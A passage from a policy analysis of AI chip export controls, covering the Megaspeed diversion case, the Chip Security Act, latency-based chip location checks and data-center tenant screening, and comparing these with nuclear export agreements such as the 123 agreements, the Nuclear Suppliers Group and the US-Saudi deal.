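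Criminal cases offer another way to estimate the number of smuggled chips. By November 2026 US prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations with smuggling "billions of dollars' worth" of semiconductors, according to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). If that means at least $2 billion, it would buy about 46,000 chips at the roughly $43,000 per chip that Indosat paid for complete racks, or 80,000 at an H100's price of about $25,000. The true number could be lower, because smugglers charge more than list prices, officials may have stopped some shipments, and courts have not yet tested every charge. It could also be much higher, because prosecutors may not have found every smuggling network.

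Nvidia's published sales figures are little help in tracing diverted chips. Singapore accounted for about 22 percent of the company's revenue in early 2025, but Nvidia reports sales by billing location rather than shipping destination, as Malay Mail's *Singapore reaffirms compliance with US export laws amid DeepSeek-Nvidia chip diversion concerns* (2025) explains.

Lawful rentals may matter as much as smuggling. The Chinese internet company Tencent has reserved most of the first 15,000 Blackwell chips of Datasection, a Japanese data center operator, according to ServerNews' *Японское неооблако Datasection предоставит китайской Tencent десятки тысяч подсанкционных чипов NVIDIA B200/B300*, which draws on the Financial Times. This deal and the one for INF Tech's chips in Jakarta together involve about 17,000 chips, and Blackwell chips are much faster than most of those in the officials' count.

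### Megaspeed's chips

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how hard it can be to distinguish chip diversion from the rental of computing power. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* reports that Megaspeed began in 2023 as an offshoot of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors. IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA-Powered Servers Surface at Alice Huang-Linked China Site* reports that Nvidia approved Megaspeed within four days and that it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia.

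In October 2025, The New York Times estimated Megaspeed's purchases at about $2 billion. Bloomberg later counted $4.6 billion of purchases in trade records and found that Megaspeed had rented much of the equipment to Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. Documents that Reuters obtained list $13.3 billion in deals, but that total also includes customer deposits, data center agreements and loans. One entry is a $1.52 billion order from Apex, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore, for computing power from 440 Blackwell systems. That is about $3.5 million per system, close to what Indosat paid for a rack of 72 chips. If the systems are similar racks, the order covers about 32,000 chips.

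Megaspeed's critics make two accusations that need different evidence. The first is that it let Chinese companies use advanced chips. The Apex deals support this accusation, but American rules largely allowed the practice before November 2026. The second is that it sent chips into China, which would be a crime without a licence. The Reuters documents do not show that Megaspeed sent chips there. They also do not establish who ultimately used the computing power, or whether anyone in China accessed it remotely, as Business Today's *Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip deals with Alibaba unit, others* points out.

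Restricted chips have turned up at a Shanghai data center with links to Megaspeed. Bloomberg found a rack of 72 Blackwell chips and a separate Blackwell server at the site listed in loan filings, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Alice Huang founded Megaspeed and is not related to Nvidia's chief executive. The Chinese firm that pledged the rack as collateral says it provides services to Megaspeed as part of ordinary commercial cooperation. In 2024, Megaspeed showed investors a picture of the project as its largest data center. But Bloomberg found no evidence that Megaspeed diverted the hardware, and nobody has said publicly how it got there. The Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte, which built the rack, declined to say who bought it.

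### The investigations and the blacklist

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after its monitoring picked up suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month BIS agents and Singaporean police visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, and the Justice Department then took over a criminal investigation. When the two departments published this timeline on 16 November 2026, they announced no charges against Megaspeed.

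Singapore opened its own inquiry into suspected false declarations about server purchases. Police found too little evidence that the former chief executive had committed an offence, but warned her for giving inaccurate information that played down her role, according to HeadTopics' *US says Megaspeed probe began in 2024 over export control breaches*. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

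Meanwhile, officials in Washington disagreed over whether to put the company on the Entity List, a BIS blacklist of firms that need a licence to receive American goods and are normally refused one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained publicly that his department had wanted the listing for months but that Commerce "had the pen", according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. He said the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had also supported a listing, according to Freedom Bunker's *Megablacklisted* (2026). Senator Maria Cantwell accused Commerce of delaying despite repeated warnings. President Trump backed his Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick.

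BIS listed Megaspeed and six other companies, including Apex, on 23 November 2026. Eastland and Diaz quote its reason in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*: a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips. BIS could make this judgment without finding that Megaspeed had diverted any chips. Megaspeed says its business is lawful, and it has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. Alibaba calls the listing of Apex "erroneous".

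Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on export controls, doubts the listing of Megaspeed does much. BIS left out a footnote that would extend the listing to goods made abroad with American technology, and most Nvidia chips are made in Taiwan. BIS replies that exporting advanced AI chips to Megaspeed is now illegal wherever they are made. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* largely agrees with BIS, because a separate rule already covers the fastest chips worldwide.

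### When the exporter also wants the sale

Nvidia knew more about Megaspeed's hardware than anyone else outside Megaspeed, but it also had the most revenue to lose by asking questions. In June 2025 it stopped selling to Megaspeed, which had blocked some of Nvidia's inspections, according to Huang's testimony. That was 17 months before the government's listing, but only a month after investigators had asked for Nvidia's records.

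But Nvidia did not announce the ban. A server maker that checked the Entity List in early 2026 would not have found Megaspeed on it. In November 2025, five months after the ban, Huang told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. He told senators he had believed this at the time and did not recall when he learned of the ban. Nvidia says it still has no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. But a blocked inspection is a good reason to suspect a problem, and a company has little reason to share its suspicions about a customer it earns money from.

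The Commerce Department has a similar conflict because it both promotes and polices AI exports. The New York Times alleges, in a report summarized in Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*, that Commerce Secretary Lutnick tried to weaken the restrictions on chip sales to China. The newspaper also alleges that a client of Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm he used to lead and his sons now run, will operate a Malaysian data center for a Chinese technology company.

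Another possible explanation for the delay is that Commerce kept quiet to protect the criminal investigation. The delay may also have had more to do with relations with Beijing than with Nvidia's sales, since Commerce added no companies to the Entity List between October 2025 and the Megaspeed decision and held off listing DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The reason hardly matters to a buyer deciding whether to keep its promises. Commerce saw the warning signs fairly early, noticing suspicious activity in 2024 and having agents on site by mid-2025, but it took much longer to impose a penalty.

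### Finding a chip by timing its answer

Location checks would let the exporter verify for itself where a chip is, by timing the chip's reply to a server in a known place. To confirm that the right chip is replying, the server sends a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored inside it and returns. The server then checks that the signature belongs to that chip. Because the number is random, the chip cannot prepare its answer in advance.

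Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets an answer after 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds for each direction, so the chip is within about 1,000 km:

distance ≤ 200 km/ms × 10 ms ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

Shanghai is about 3,700 km away, and a reply from there would take at least 37 milliseconds, so the chip cannot be there. Even if its owner had built a radio link that ran at the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond, the chip could be at most 1,500 km away.

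Delays always make a chip look farther away than it is, because the chip takes time to sign the number and network equipment takes time to pass it on. A smuggler gains nothing by leaving a computer in Kuala Lumpur to forward requests to China, since forwarding adds to the delay. To fake the chip's location, the smuggler would have to copy the secret key out of the chip and put it in a device near the server.

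The check locates the chip only roughly. A circle of 1,000 km around Kuala Lumpur includes Singapore and much of Sumatra, so a chip could move to another country and still pass. The timing becomes very tight near a border. Hanoi is only about 150 km from China, so a chip there would have to respond within 1.5 milliseconds to show that it had not crossed the border.

A missing response is also ambiguous, because the chip may be in China or may be broken, switched off or disconnected. If 1 percent of a site's 10,000 chips are under repair on a given day, 100 will not respond even though they haven't been diverted, so someone still has to visit the site to check.

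Above all, the timing doesn't show who is using the chip. A location check would probably have exposed the Blackwell rack in Shanghai if its owner had left it connected, but INF Tech's chips in Jakarta would have passed.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's own tool

Congress is close to requiring some kind of check. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. In early December, House and Senate leaders agreed to include it in the annual defense bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has not yet passed that bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

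The act would give the Commerce Department a year to require that advanced chips sent abroad have a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal diversion. The mechanism need not be part of the chip. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company attestations and location signals as options. These options differ greatly, because an attestation is only a signed statement. Megaspeed already says publicly that it obeys the law, so BIS would have learned little from a signed statement saying the same.

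Chipmakers would also have to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. This requirement could help more than the technology in a case like Megaspeed's, if Commerce counted a customer's refusal of an inspection as information Nvidia had to report.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's staff told him in private that of course they could do it. He has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked. But IFP says Nvidia's Blackwell chips already support location checks, which makes the "infeasible" objection hard to accept for new chips, though the objection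 is stronger for older chips already abroad.

Others think the bill is too weak. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer with no legal background, points out that inspections under the March text would be "periodic". An owner who knows the date can hide violations beforehand, which is why nuclear inspectors also make visits at short notice. Rehman also considers a year too long to wait.

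Nvidia has released software called Fleet Intelligence, which Huang presented to the Senate as a way to detect and prevent smuggling, according to Sözcü's *Nvidia CEO'su 11 saat sorgulandı*. If data centers can remove the software or decline to install it, only honest operators will run it. Even if they can't remove it, Nvidia gets the first warning and still has a commercial interest in selling chips. A law requiring Nvidia to pass such warnings to BIS would solve part of that problem.

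Congress is also considering rewards for people who report violations that signals can't detect. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate has passed, would give whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines that result from their information (Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*). A warehouse clerk who reported false labels could receive at least $10 million of a $100 million fine, far more than most employers could offer them to stay quiet.

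### What a data center can learn about its tenants

Only the company that rents out the computing power is well placed to find out who uses it. Since November 2026, BIS has required suppliers to obtain the data center's customer records, so the quality of those records matters a great deal.

An operator renting out computing power has to check more than a customer's name and address. It has to ask who owns the customer, who is paying and for whom the customer is buying. Apex, for example, is a Singaporean company, and only an ownership check reveals its link to Alibaba. In Datasection's deal, a Tokyo firm called NowNaw reportedly stands between the operator and Tencent, so a check of the direct customer alone would have found only a Japanese company.

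Payments are the best clue when checking a large tenant. Apex paid one refundable deposit of $2.12 billion, which would make any operator wonder where the money came from. Small tenants are harder to check. Five apparently unrelated companies might each rent 200 H100s for the same Chinese developer. Their combined 1,000 chips would exceed BIS's threshold of about 750, but the operator would know this only if it discovered that the companies were connected.

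Usage records can also help show what a tenant is doing. If thousands of linked chips run at full load for weeks, the tenant is probably training a model, while use that rises by day and falls at night suggests that it is serving the public. But Indosat could not use these patterns to confirm INF Tech's statement that it would work on finance and health care and had no links to military research, or to tell whether the resulting models would refuse a harmful request.

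An operator that finds a forbidden tenant must be willing to give up that tenant's business. Datasection's contracts let it withdraw if Washington changes the rules on China, and the company has said that withdrawing might stop work for about a week, because other customers are waiting. While computing power is scarce, an operator loses little revenue by enforcing the rules. If supply caught up with demand, Datasection would have a much stronger reason to keep Tencent.

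## The nuclear precedent: Atoms for Peace and cooperation agreements

Nuclear suppliers have sold reactors and fuel under conditions for about seventy years, and their record is the best-documented test of the leverage argument. Like today's chip exporters, they sold useful technology that could also serve a dangerous purpose. A reactor that makes electricity also turns some of its uranium fuel into plutonium, which can be used in a bomb.

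### Eisenhower's offer and the inspectors

After 1945 the United States tried to keep nuclear technology secret, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain tested one in 1952. In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a different approach, known as Atoms for Peace, to the United Nations. According to the Department of Energy's *December 1953* (1993), he suggested that all nuclear nations give weapons-grade uranium and other materials to a new international agency, which would share them with other countries for peaceful uses such as agriculture. Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which let the United States cooperate with foreign nuclear programs under formal agreements.

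The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957. Milestone Documents' *Dwight D. Eisenhower* notes that it had to both promote nuclear power and discourage the spread of weapons. The US Commerce Department now has a similar dual role, since it both promotes and polices AI exports. The IAEA never became the large fuel bank Eisenhower had described, because suppliers preferred to deal directly with their customers. Its inspections, which nuclear specialists call "safeguards" (unrelated to the safeguards in an AI model), mattered more.

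Much of an inspector's work is bookkeeping. The operator of a plant reports how much nuclear material it holds, and inspectors weigh and sample the material to check. Between visits they rely on seals and cameras. They then calculate how much is missing:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 280 kg. It should have 520 kg left. If inspectors find 517 kg, 3 kg is missing, which is less than the 8 kg the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb. The method works less well at very large plants. If a plant handles 8,000 kg a year and the measurements are off by 1 percent, the error is 80 kg, enough for ten bombs.

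The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 required all members without nuclear weapons not to acquire them and to accept IAEA checks on all their nuclear material. But routine inspections covered only places where such material was present. In the early 1990s, the world learned that Iraq and North Korea had worked on weapons in secret. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors access to more places, including undeclared sites. The Arms Control Association (2026), an American group that campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, counts 144 countries that have ratified such an agreement.

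### What a 123 agreement must contain

American companies may not export reactors or reactor fuel to a country until its government has signed a 123 agreement, named after a section of the Atomic Energy Act. In 1978 Congress made the terms much stricter through the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act. Kerr and Nikitin (2026), in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, list nine requirements for a partner without nuclear weapons:

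- Inspections of the transferred material and equipment continue forever.
- The IAEA can inspect all of the country's nuclear material, whoever supplied it.
- Nothing transferred goes into an explosive device or serves any other military purpose.
- Washington can demand its exports back if the country tests a device or breaks its agreement with the IAEA.
- The country passes nothing on without American consent.
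- It guards the material.
- It gets American approval before enriching uranium or reprocessing used fuel.
- It gets approval before storing plutonium or highly enriched uranium.
- The same duties apply to anything it builds with sensitive technology from the United States.

Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel. Both can supply a power program or a weapons program, so suppliers worry about them more than about reactors.

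The duties also apply to material produced with the exports. If a country burns French fuel in an American reactor, it still needs American approval to extract the plutonium from the spent fuel. The closest equivalent in AI is the condition in the January 2026 chip rule that restricts how Chinese cloud companies pass on weights trained on licensed H200s.

Congress has 90 days of continuous session to review each agreement. An agreement that meets all nine requirements takes effect unless Congress passes a resolution against it, and the president can veto that resolution. If the president waives a requirement, Congress must vote to approve the agreement. Even with an agreement in force, each export needs its own authorization. The main text of each agreement is public, whereas outsiders know the chip deals with the Gulf states mostly from official summaries.

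### A test in India and a sale to Brazil

Canada supplied India with a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States supplied heavy water to run it. India promised to use them peacefully but did not have to let inspectors check. In May 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from the reactor and called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion", which its promise had not expressly ruled out.

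The exporters had asked for too little and could not see what India was doing, so two premises of the leverage argument failed. They also responded unevenly. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, but the United States kept sending fuel to an Indian power station at Tarapur for several years. When the 1978 act made further shipments difficult, France supplied the fuel instead. India had trouble buying foreign reactors for three decades, yet it kept its weapons program. In 2006 Congress passed a law exempting India from some of the requirements for nuclear cooperation. The Bush administration expected the resulting cooperation agreement to bring reactor sales, but according to the Arms Control Association, no American company has sold India a reactor since the agreement was completed in 2008.

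Competition between suppliers can let a country buy technology that one supplier refuses to sell, as Brazil did in the 1970s. The American company Westinghouse was building Brazil's first nuclear power station, but the US government would not supply enrichment or reprocessing plants. In 1974 it also stopped taking new orders for enriched fuel, which made Brazil doubt that it could rely on American supply. In June 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil up to eight reactors, along with the enrichment and reprocessing technology the Americans had refused.

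This is a fairly clear example of the spread argument's third premise, that rivalry makes sellers demand less of buyers. West Germany still insisted on inspections, but it relaxed the limit on what a buyer could have, the limit that had lost Westinghouse the business. Brazil received far less than the contract promised. It had completed only one of the German reactors by 2001, and the German enrichment method never proved practical. Meanwhile, its armed forces developed a different method in a secret program that inspectors could not visit. Export conditions could not cover work that Brazil did by itself, even though its engineers had gained experience from the official program.

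### The suppliers agree

Seven supplier countries, including West Germany, France and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975 to stop buyers from playing them off against each other. Their guidelines, published in 1978, called for inspections and physical protection of exports and for restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. France abandoned sales of reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. West Germany kept its contract with Brazil but said it would sell no more reprocessing technology.

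Suppliers can jointly impose conditions that would make any one of them lose the sale if it acted alone. In the earlier bargaining example, a buyer values the American offer at 100 and a rival's at 60. Suppose a condition reduces an offer's value to the buyer by 50. If only Washington demands it, the American offer falls to 50 and the buyer goes to the rival. If both suppliers demand it, the offers are worth 50 and 10, and the buyer still prefers the American one.

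The group, now called the Nuclear Suppliers Group, has 48 members. In 1992 it required buyers without nuclear weapons to accept inspections of all their nuclear material. In 2011 it made the Additional Protocol, or a comparable regional arrangement, a condition for selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. The guidelines are not legally binding, and members sometimes ignore or stretch them. China joined in 2004 and has since built more reactors in Pakistan, which does not allow inspections of all its sites. China says a contract from before it joined covers the reactors.

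### The Emirati promise and the Saudi deal

In its 2009 agreement, the UAE went beyond what American law requires and permanently renounced enrichment and reprocessing, terms that became known as the "gold standard", as the Cato Institute's *Three Problems with the US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* explains. The UAE probably gave up little, since it could buy fuel abroad and wanted to show that its program differed from Iran's. Later that year it ordered its reactors from a South Korean group. Because the Korean design contained American technology, the US government still had some control over the sale, just as it claims authority over Nvidia chips made in Taiwan.

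The United States wanted Saudi Arabia to give up the option of enriching uranium and to adopt the Additional Protocol. Saudi Arabia refused, and talks stalled for more than a decade until the Trump administration dropped both demands. The two governments signed a 30-year agreement in July 2026, and Trump sent it to Congress on 24 August. In early December the Senate was about to vote on blocking it. WPXI's *Trump's Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote* reports that the deal would take effect after 14 December unless both chambers voted against it, and that Trump could veto their resolution.

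Before Saudi Arabia can receive enrichment technology under the agreement, it and the United States must study the question for two years and then both consent in writing. Enrichment could go no higher than 5 percent, a normal level for reactor fuel, unless a further study supported up to 20 percent. Weapons usually need about 90 percent, but reaching 20 percent takes most of the work needed to get there. According to an official memo reported in NPR's *Trump administration signs commercial nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026), Washington has no duty to transfer any of this technology.

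The IAEA will carry out extra inspections under a separate US-Saudi agreement instead of the Additional Protocol. These inspections will cover only the sites where the two countries work together.

| | Ordinary IAEA inspections | Additional Protocol | US-Saudi arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research sites without nuclear material | No routine access | Access | Only at joint sites |
| Uranium mines | No routine access | Access | Apparently none if Saudi Arabia runs them alone |
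| Short-notice visits | Limited | Yes | 24 hours' notice at joint sites, or two if inspectors are already there |
| Undeclared sites | Special inspection on request | Access to resolve questions | The two governments consult with the IAEA |
| Environmental samples | Limited | Can cover wide areas | Only at specific locations |

*The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought*, published in War on the Rocks, makes the strongest case for the deal. It argues that Washington has a near-veto over the whole program because Saudi Arabia agrees to do sensitive work only with the United States and only at the joint sites. Any secret plant would clearly break the agreement. The article also notes that the IAEA found Iran in violation under ordinary inspection rules before reporting it to the UN Security Council in 2006. The IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, has called the deal's inspection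 terms satisfactory.

However, a veto does not help inspectors find a plant that Saudi Arabia hides, which is what the Additional Protocol is for. Iraq deceived inspectors who were looking mainly at declared material, so the narrower arrangement repeats a weakness that the IAEA spent years correcting. Saudi leaders have said they would seek a bomb if Iran got one. Two side letters to the deal are classified, though Senator Jeff Merkley, who has read them, says there is no reason to keep them secret.

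### Did China or Russia force the concession?

Secretary of State Marco Rubio argues that the deal keeps Saudi Arabia from building its program with China and Russia. Saudi officials have long raised that possibility, according to Khaleej Times' *US says it reaches nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026). The threat is credible for reactors, because Saudi Arabia has sought bids from Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies, and the suppliers' guidelines allow reactor sales without the Additional Protocol. Washington would have asked for more than its rivals had to if it had insisted on the protocol.

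The threat is much weaker for enrichment. The guidelines discourage sales of enrichment technology, and neither Russia nor China has supplied it to Saudi Arabia. The Arms Control Association adds that Russia's Rosatom prefers to sell fuel for a reactor's whole life, so it would lose money by helping a customer make its own. Competition is therefore a better explanation for Washington giving up the Additional Protocol than for the path to enrichment.

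The administration had other aims too. The reactors would bring Westinghouse a project worth tens of billions of dollars, according to The Straits Times' *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*. Trump has also said the deal depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognized Israel, but the agreement's text contains no such condition.

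The 2009 agreement lets the UAE request new talks if a neighbor gets better terms. Exame's *Por que a aposta nuclear da Arábia Saudita acirra disputa* (2026), citing a CSIS analysis, reports that South Korea also has limits on enrichment, and that a wider concession to Saudi Arabia could lead both South Korea and the UAE to seek looser limits.

### Do peaceful exports lead to weapons?

In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann examined whether civilian nuclear exports made weapons more likely overall, which single cases cannot show. He collected more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and compared countries year by year, allowing for differences such as wealth and military rivalry. Countries that received more civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programs and to build weapons, especially if they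 faced a security threat. Fuhrmann argues that civilian projects train scientists and provide equipment, which makes a later weapons program cheaper and more tempting.

A government that already wants a bomb may seek civilian help for that reason, in which case the help is partly a result of its weapons plans. Statistical controls can reduce this problem but not remove it, because governments hide such plans. Another objection is that "peaceful help" is too broad a category. In *Importing the Bomb* (2009), Matthew Kroenig separated sensitive help, such as enrichment and reprocessing plants or weapon designs, from ordinary civilian cooperation, and found that sensitive help made countries more likely to acquire weapons. On that view, the suppliers were right to restrict a few technologies tightly and sell the rest.

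Nicholas Miller reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He looked at whether countries had nuclear energy programs, not how many agreements they had signed. Countries with such programs were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons, even though they had more technical skill. Miller argues that this is because foreign governments watch these programs closely, which makes a secret weapons effort more likely to come to light, and because a country that depends on foreign fuel and parts has more to lose from sanctions.

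Taiwan's reactors, for example, supplied a large share of its electricity and ran on American fuel. When Washington pressed Taiwan to end its secret weapons work, most decisively in 1988, it could therefore threaten Taiwan's power supply, which gave it far more leverage than refusing a sale would have.

The findings conflict less than they appear to. India made its plutonium in a research reactor, and many of the agreements Fuhrmann studies cover research and training, while Miller studies programs to generate power. A country can learn a great deal from a small research reactor without depending on anyone for its electricity. So technical help seems to add the most danger when it transfers skills without creating lasting dependence. Only ten countries have built nuclear weapons, so all these studies rest on few cases, and reclassifying two or three of them could change the results.

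### Comparing nuclear and AI exports

Cullen O'Keefe drew the comparison directly in *Chips for Peace* (2024), proposing that the United States and its allies regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits with other countries, and use their control of chips to stop outsiders from undercutting the rules. OpenAI's leaders had suggested an IAEA-like body for the most powerful AI systems in *Governance of Superintelligence* (2023). Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House rejected such proposals the same year in *The Nuclear Governance Model Won't Work for AI*. One of their main objections is that inspectors can't define and measure AI as they can nuclear material.

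| | Nuclear exports | AI exports |
|---|---|---|
| What changes hands | Material that inspectors can weigh | Chips that inspectors can count; weights that anyone with a copy can duplicate |
| What the buyer needs later | New fuel every year or two | Newer chips, if it wants to stay competitive |
| How the exporter checks | Inspectors, seals, cameras, samples | Customer records, location checks, occasional visits |
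| Shared norm | A treaty with nearly every country as a member | No comparable treaty |
| Suppliers | A few reactor makers, with common guidelines | Mostly American vendors for the best chips; many developers for models |

Afina and Lewis's objection is strong for models. A country that secretly removes 8 kg of plutonium leaves a gap in its stock, but copying a model's weights leaves the original unchanged. An exporter also cannot demand the return of every copy. The objection is weaker for chips, which have serial numbers and sit in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. An inspector could more easily count 10,000 chips than measure the plutonium in a reprocessing plant.

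Counting chips reveals less than measuring uranium enrichment, though. Instruments can distinguish uranium enriched to 5 percent from uranium enriched to 90 percent, and inspectors can infer a good deal from this about what the owner can do with it. Chips running at full load look much the same whether they are training a model for hospitals or one for cyberattacks. A nuclear-style inspection could verify a promise about the number and location of chips, but a promise about how models behave would need a different test.

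Supplying nuclear fuel also gives an exporter more leverage than supplying new chips. A reactor needs fuel to keep producing electricity, so a cut-off hurts the buyer within a year or two, while a data center with old chips keeps working but becomes less competitive. An American cloud company is more like a fuel supplier because it can withdraw a service that the buyer uses every day. Miller's findings suggest that this kind of dependence discourages cheating, which supports the IFP's preference for exporting cloud services over hardware.

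Nuclear exporters can also appeal to an agreement that most buyers have already accepted. Under the NPT, countries without nuclear weapons gave up the right to build them and kept access to peaceful technology, so a buyer that refuses inspections stands out. AI buyers have made no comparable commitment, and exporters have to negotiate for conditions that nuclear exporters can partly take for granted. A Malaysian or Brazilian operator that refuses to screen its tenants for Chinese ownership breaks no shared promise, and its government may well regard the demand as American trade policy.

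### Which suppliers would have to agree

The London meetings matter most for AI policy, because conditions on sensitive nuclear exports were hard to keep while any large supplier was willing to sell on looser terms. The United States could not stop the Brazilian sale by restraining Westinghouse. It needed West Germany and France to accept similar limits. The Soviet Union, though a military rival, also joined the agreement, as neither superpower wanted its customers to acquire bombs.

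Washington does not yet need an agreement with Beijing to set minimum conditions on large orders of advanced chips. Huawei cannot fill those orders, so minimum licensing conditions that bind American companies can do much of what the London guidelines did. That will change if Chinese production grows enough to serve foreign customers. A shared rule would be easier to negotiate before then, while Beijing has few chip exports to give up.

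Washington and Beijing would now need each other's cooperation to set safety rules for open-weight models. If only Washington required developers to test these models before release, a buyer who disliked the delay could download a Chinese one. A rule imposed only by Beijing would have the same weakness. Beijing's draft export controls could give it the legal means to hold its own developers to a common standard. But smaller developers elsewhere could still publish models, as could anyone who had improved one they had already downloaded. A suppliers' group for models would probably have to limit itself to the most capable systems, which few companies can afford to train.

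Timing is a larger problem for AI than it was for nuclear exports. Nuclear suppliers met in London after India's test, and the IAEA wrote the Additional Protocol after it learned about Iraq's secret weapons program. There was still time to tighten the rules after these failures because a country that cheated needed years, and more equipment, to build an arsenal. If a dangerous AI model's weights are published before suppliers reach an agreement, the agreement can restrict only later models.

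## Frontier-scale computing in third countries

A suppliers' agreement on the most capable models would have to cover everywhere a company can train one, which now includes some third countries. Frontier-scale compute is enough computing power to train a model nearly as capable as the best available at the time, or to run such a model for very many users.

The threshold for frontier-scale computing rises quickly. The research organization Epoch AI estimates the size of data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements. Its *AI data centers* reports that the record for a single site doubles every seven months by computing capacity and every ten months by electrical power. Capacity grows faster because newer chips do more work per watt. In late November 2026 the largest site was Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, with the estimated computing power of about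 1.5 million H100s. If the trend continues, the record will reach about 5.3 million by January 2028, and a site with a million H100-equivalents will have fallen from two-thirds of the record to less than a fifth in 13 months. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), already treats a 100-megawatt data center as too small for frontier training.

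Running a model takes less concentrated hardware than training one. An operator can send users' requests to many separate sites, whereas the chips in a large training run work best close together. A site too small to train a frontier model can therefore still serve one to millions of people.

### Capacity outside the United States and China

The United States hosted about 75 percent of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025, and the European Union less than 5 percent, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. These shares are based on where the chips are located, and American companies also keep chips abroad. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of all AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count.

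The clearest example of frontier-scale capacity in a third country is in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* lists a site there with 473 megawatts of IT power, which covers only the computers. Cooling and other equipment add 20 to 50 percent. The site has an estimated capacity of 584,000 H100-equivalents, about 40 percent of Colossus 2's. This is almost 4 percent of the world total of 15 million reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), though that total dates from January. An earlier version of Epoch AI's ranking placed Nusajaya fifth in the world by power, behind four American sites, but it was no longer in the top five by 30 November.

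About half of that capacity is a forecast. Epoch AI estimated that 240 megawatts were running in April 2026 and assumed that four nearly finished buildings would reach full capacity by October. Globaia (2026), which republished Epoch AI's data in September, also lists much smaller sites in Norway and Australia.

| Site | Operating IT power | H100-equivalents | Still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nusajaya, Malaysia | 473 MW, about half of it a forecast | 584,000 | None listed |
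| CoreWeave, Norway | 42 MW | 51,000 | None listed |
| Firmus, Melbourne | 41 MW (estimate) | 46,000 | None listed |
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | None confirmed | None confirmed | 200 MW due in December 2026, 800 MW more by 2028 |
| Rest of the Abu Dhabi campus | None | None | 4,000 MW, on paper |

The tracker covered an estimated 44 percent of global AI compute in September 2026, so it may be missing other large foreign sites.

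### The campus in Abu Dhabi

The Emirati project would be far larger than any of the others. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a one-gigawatt data center within a planned five-gigawatt campus and called it the largest such deployment outside the United States. The first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, is a project of G42 with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank.

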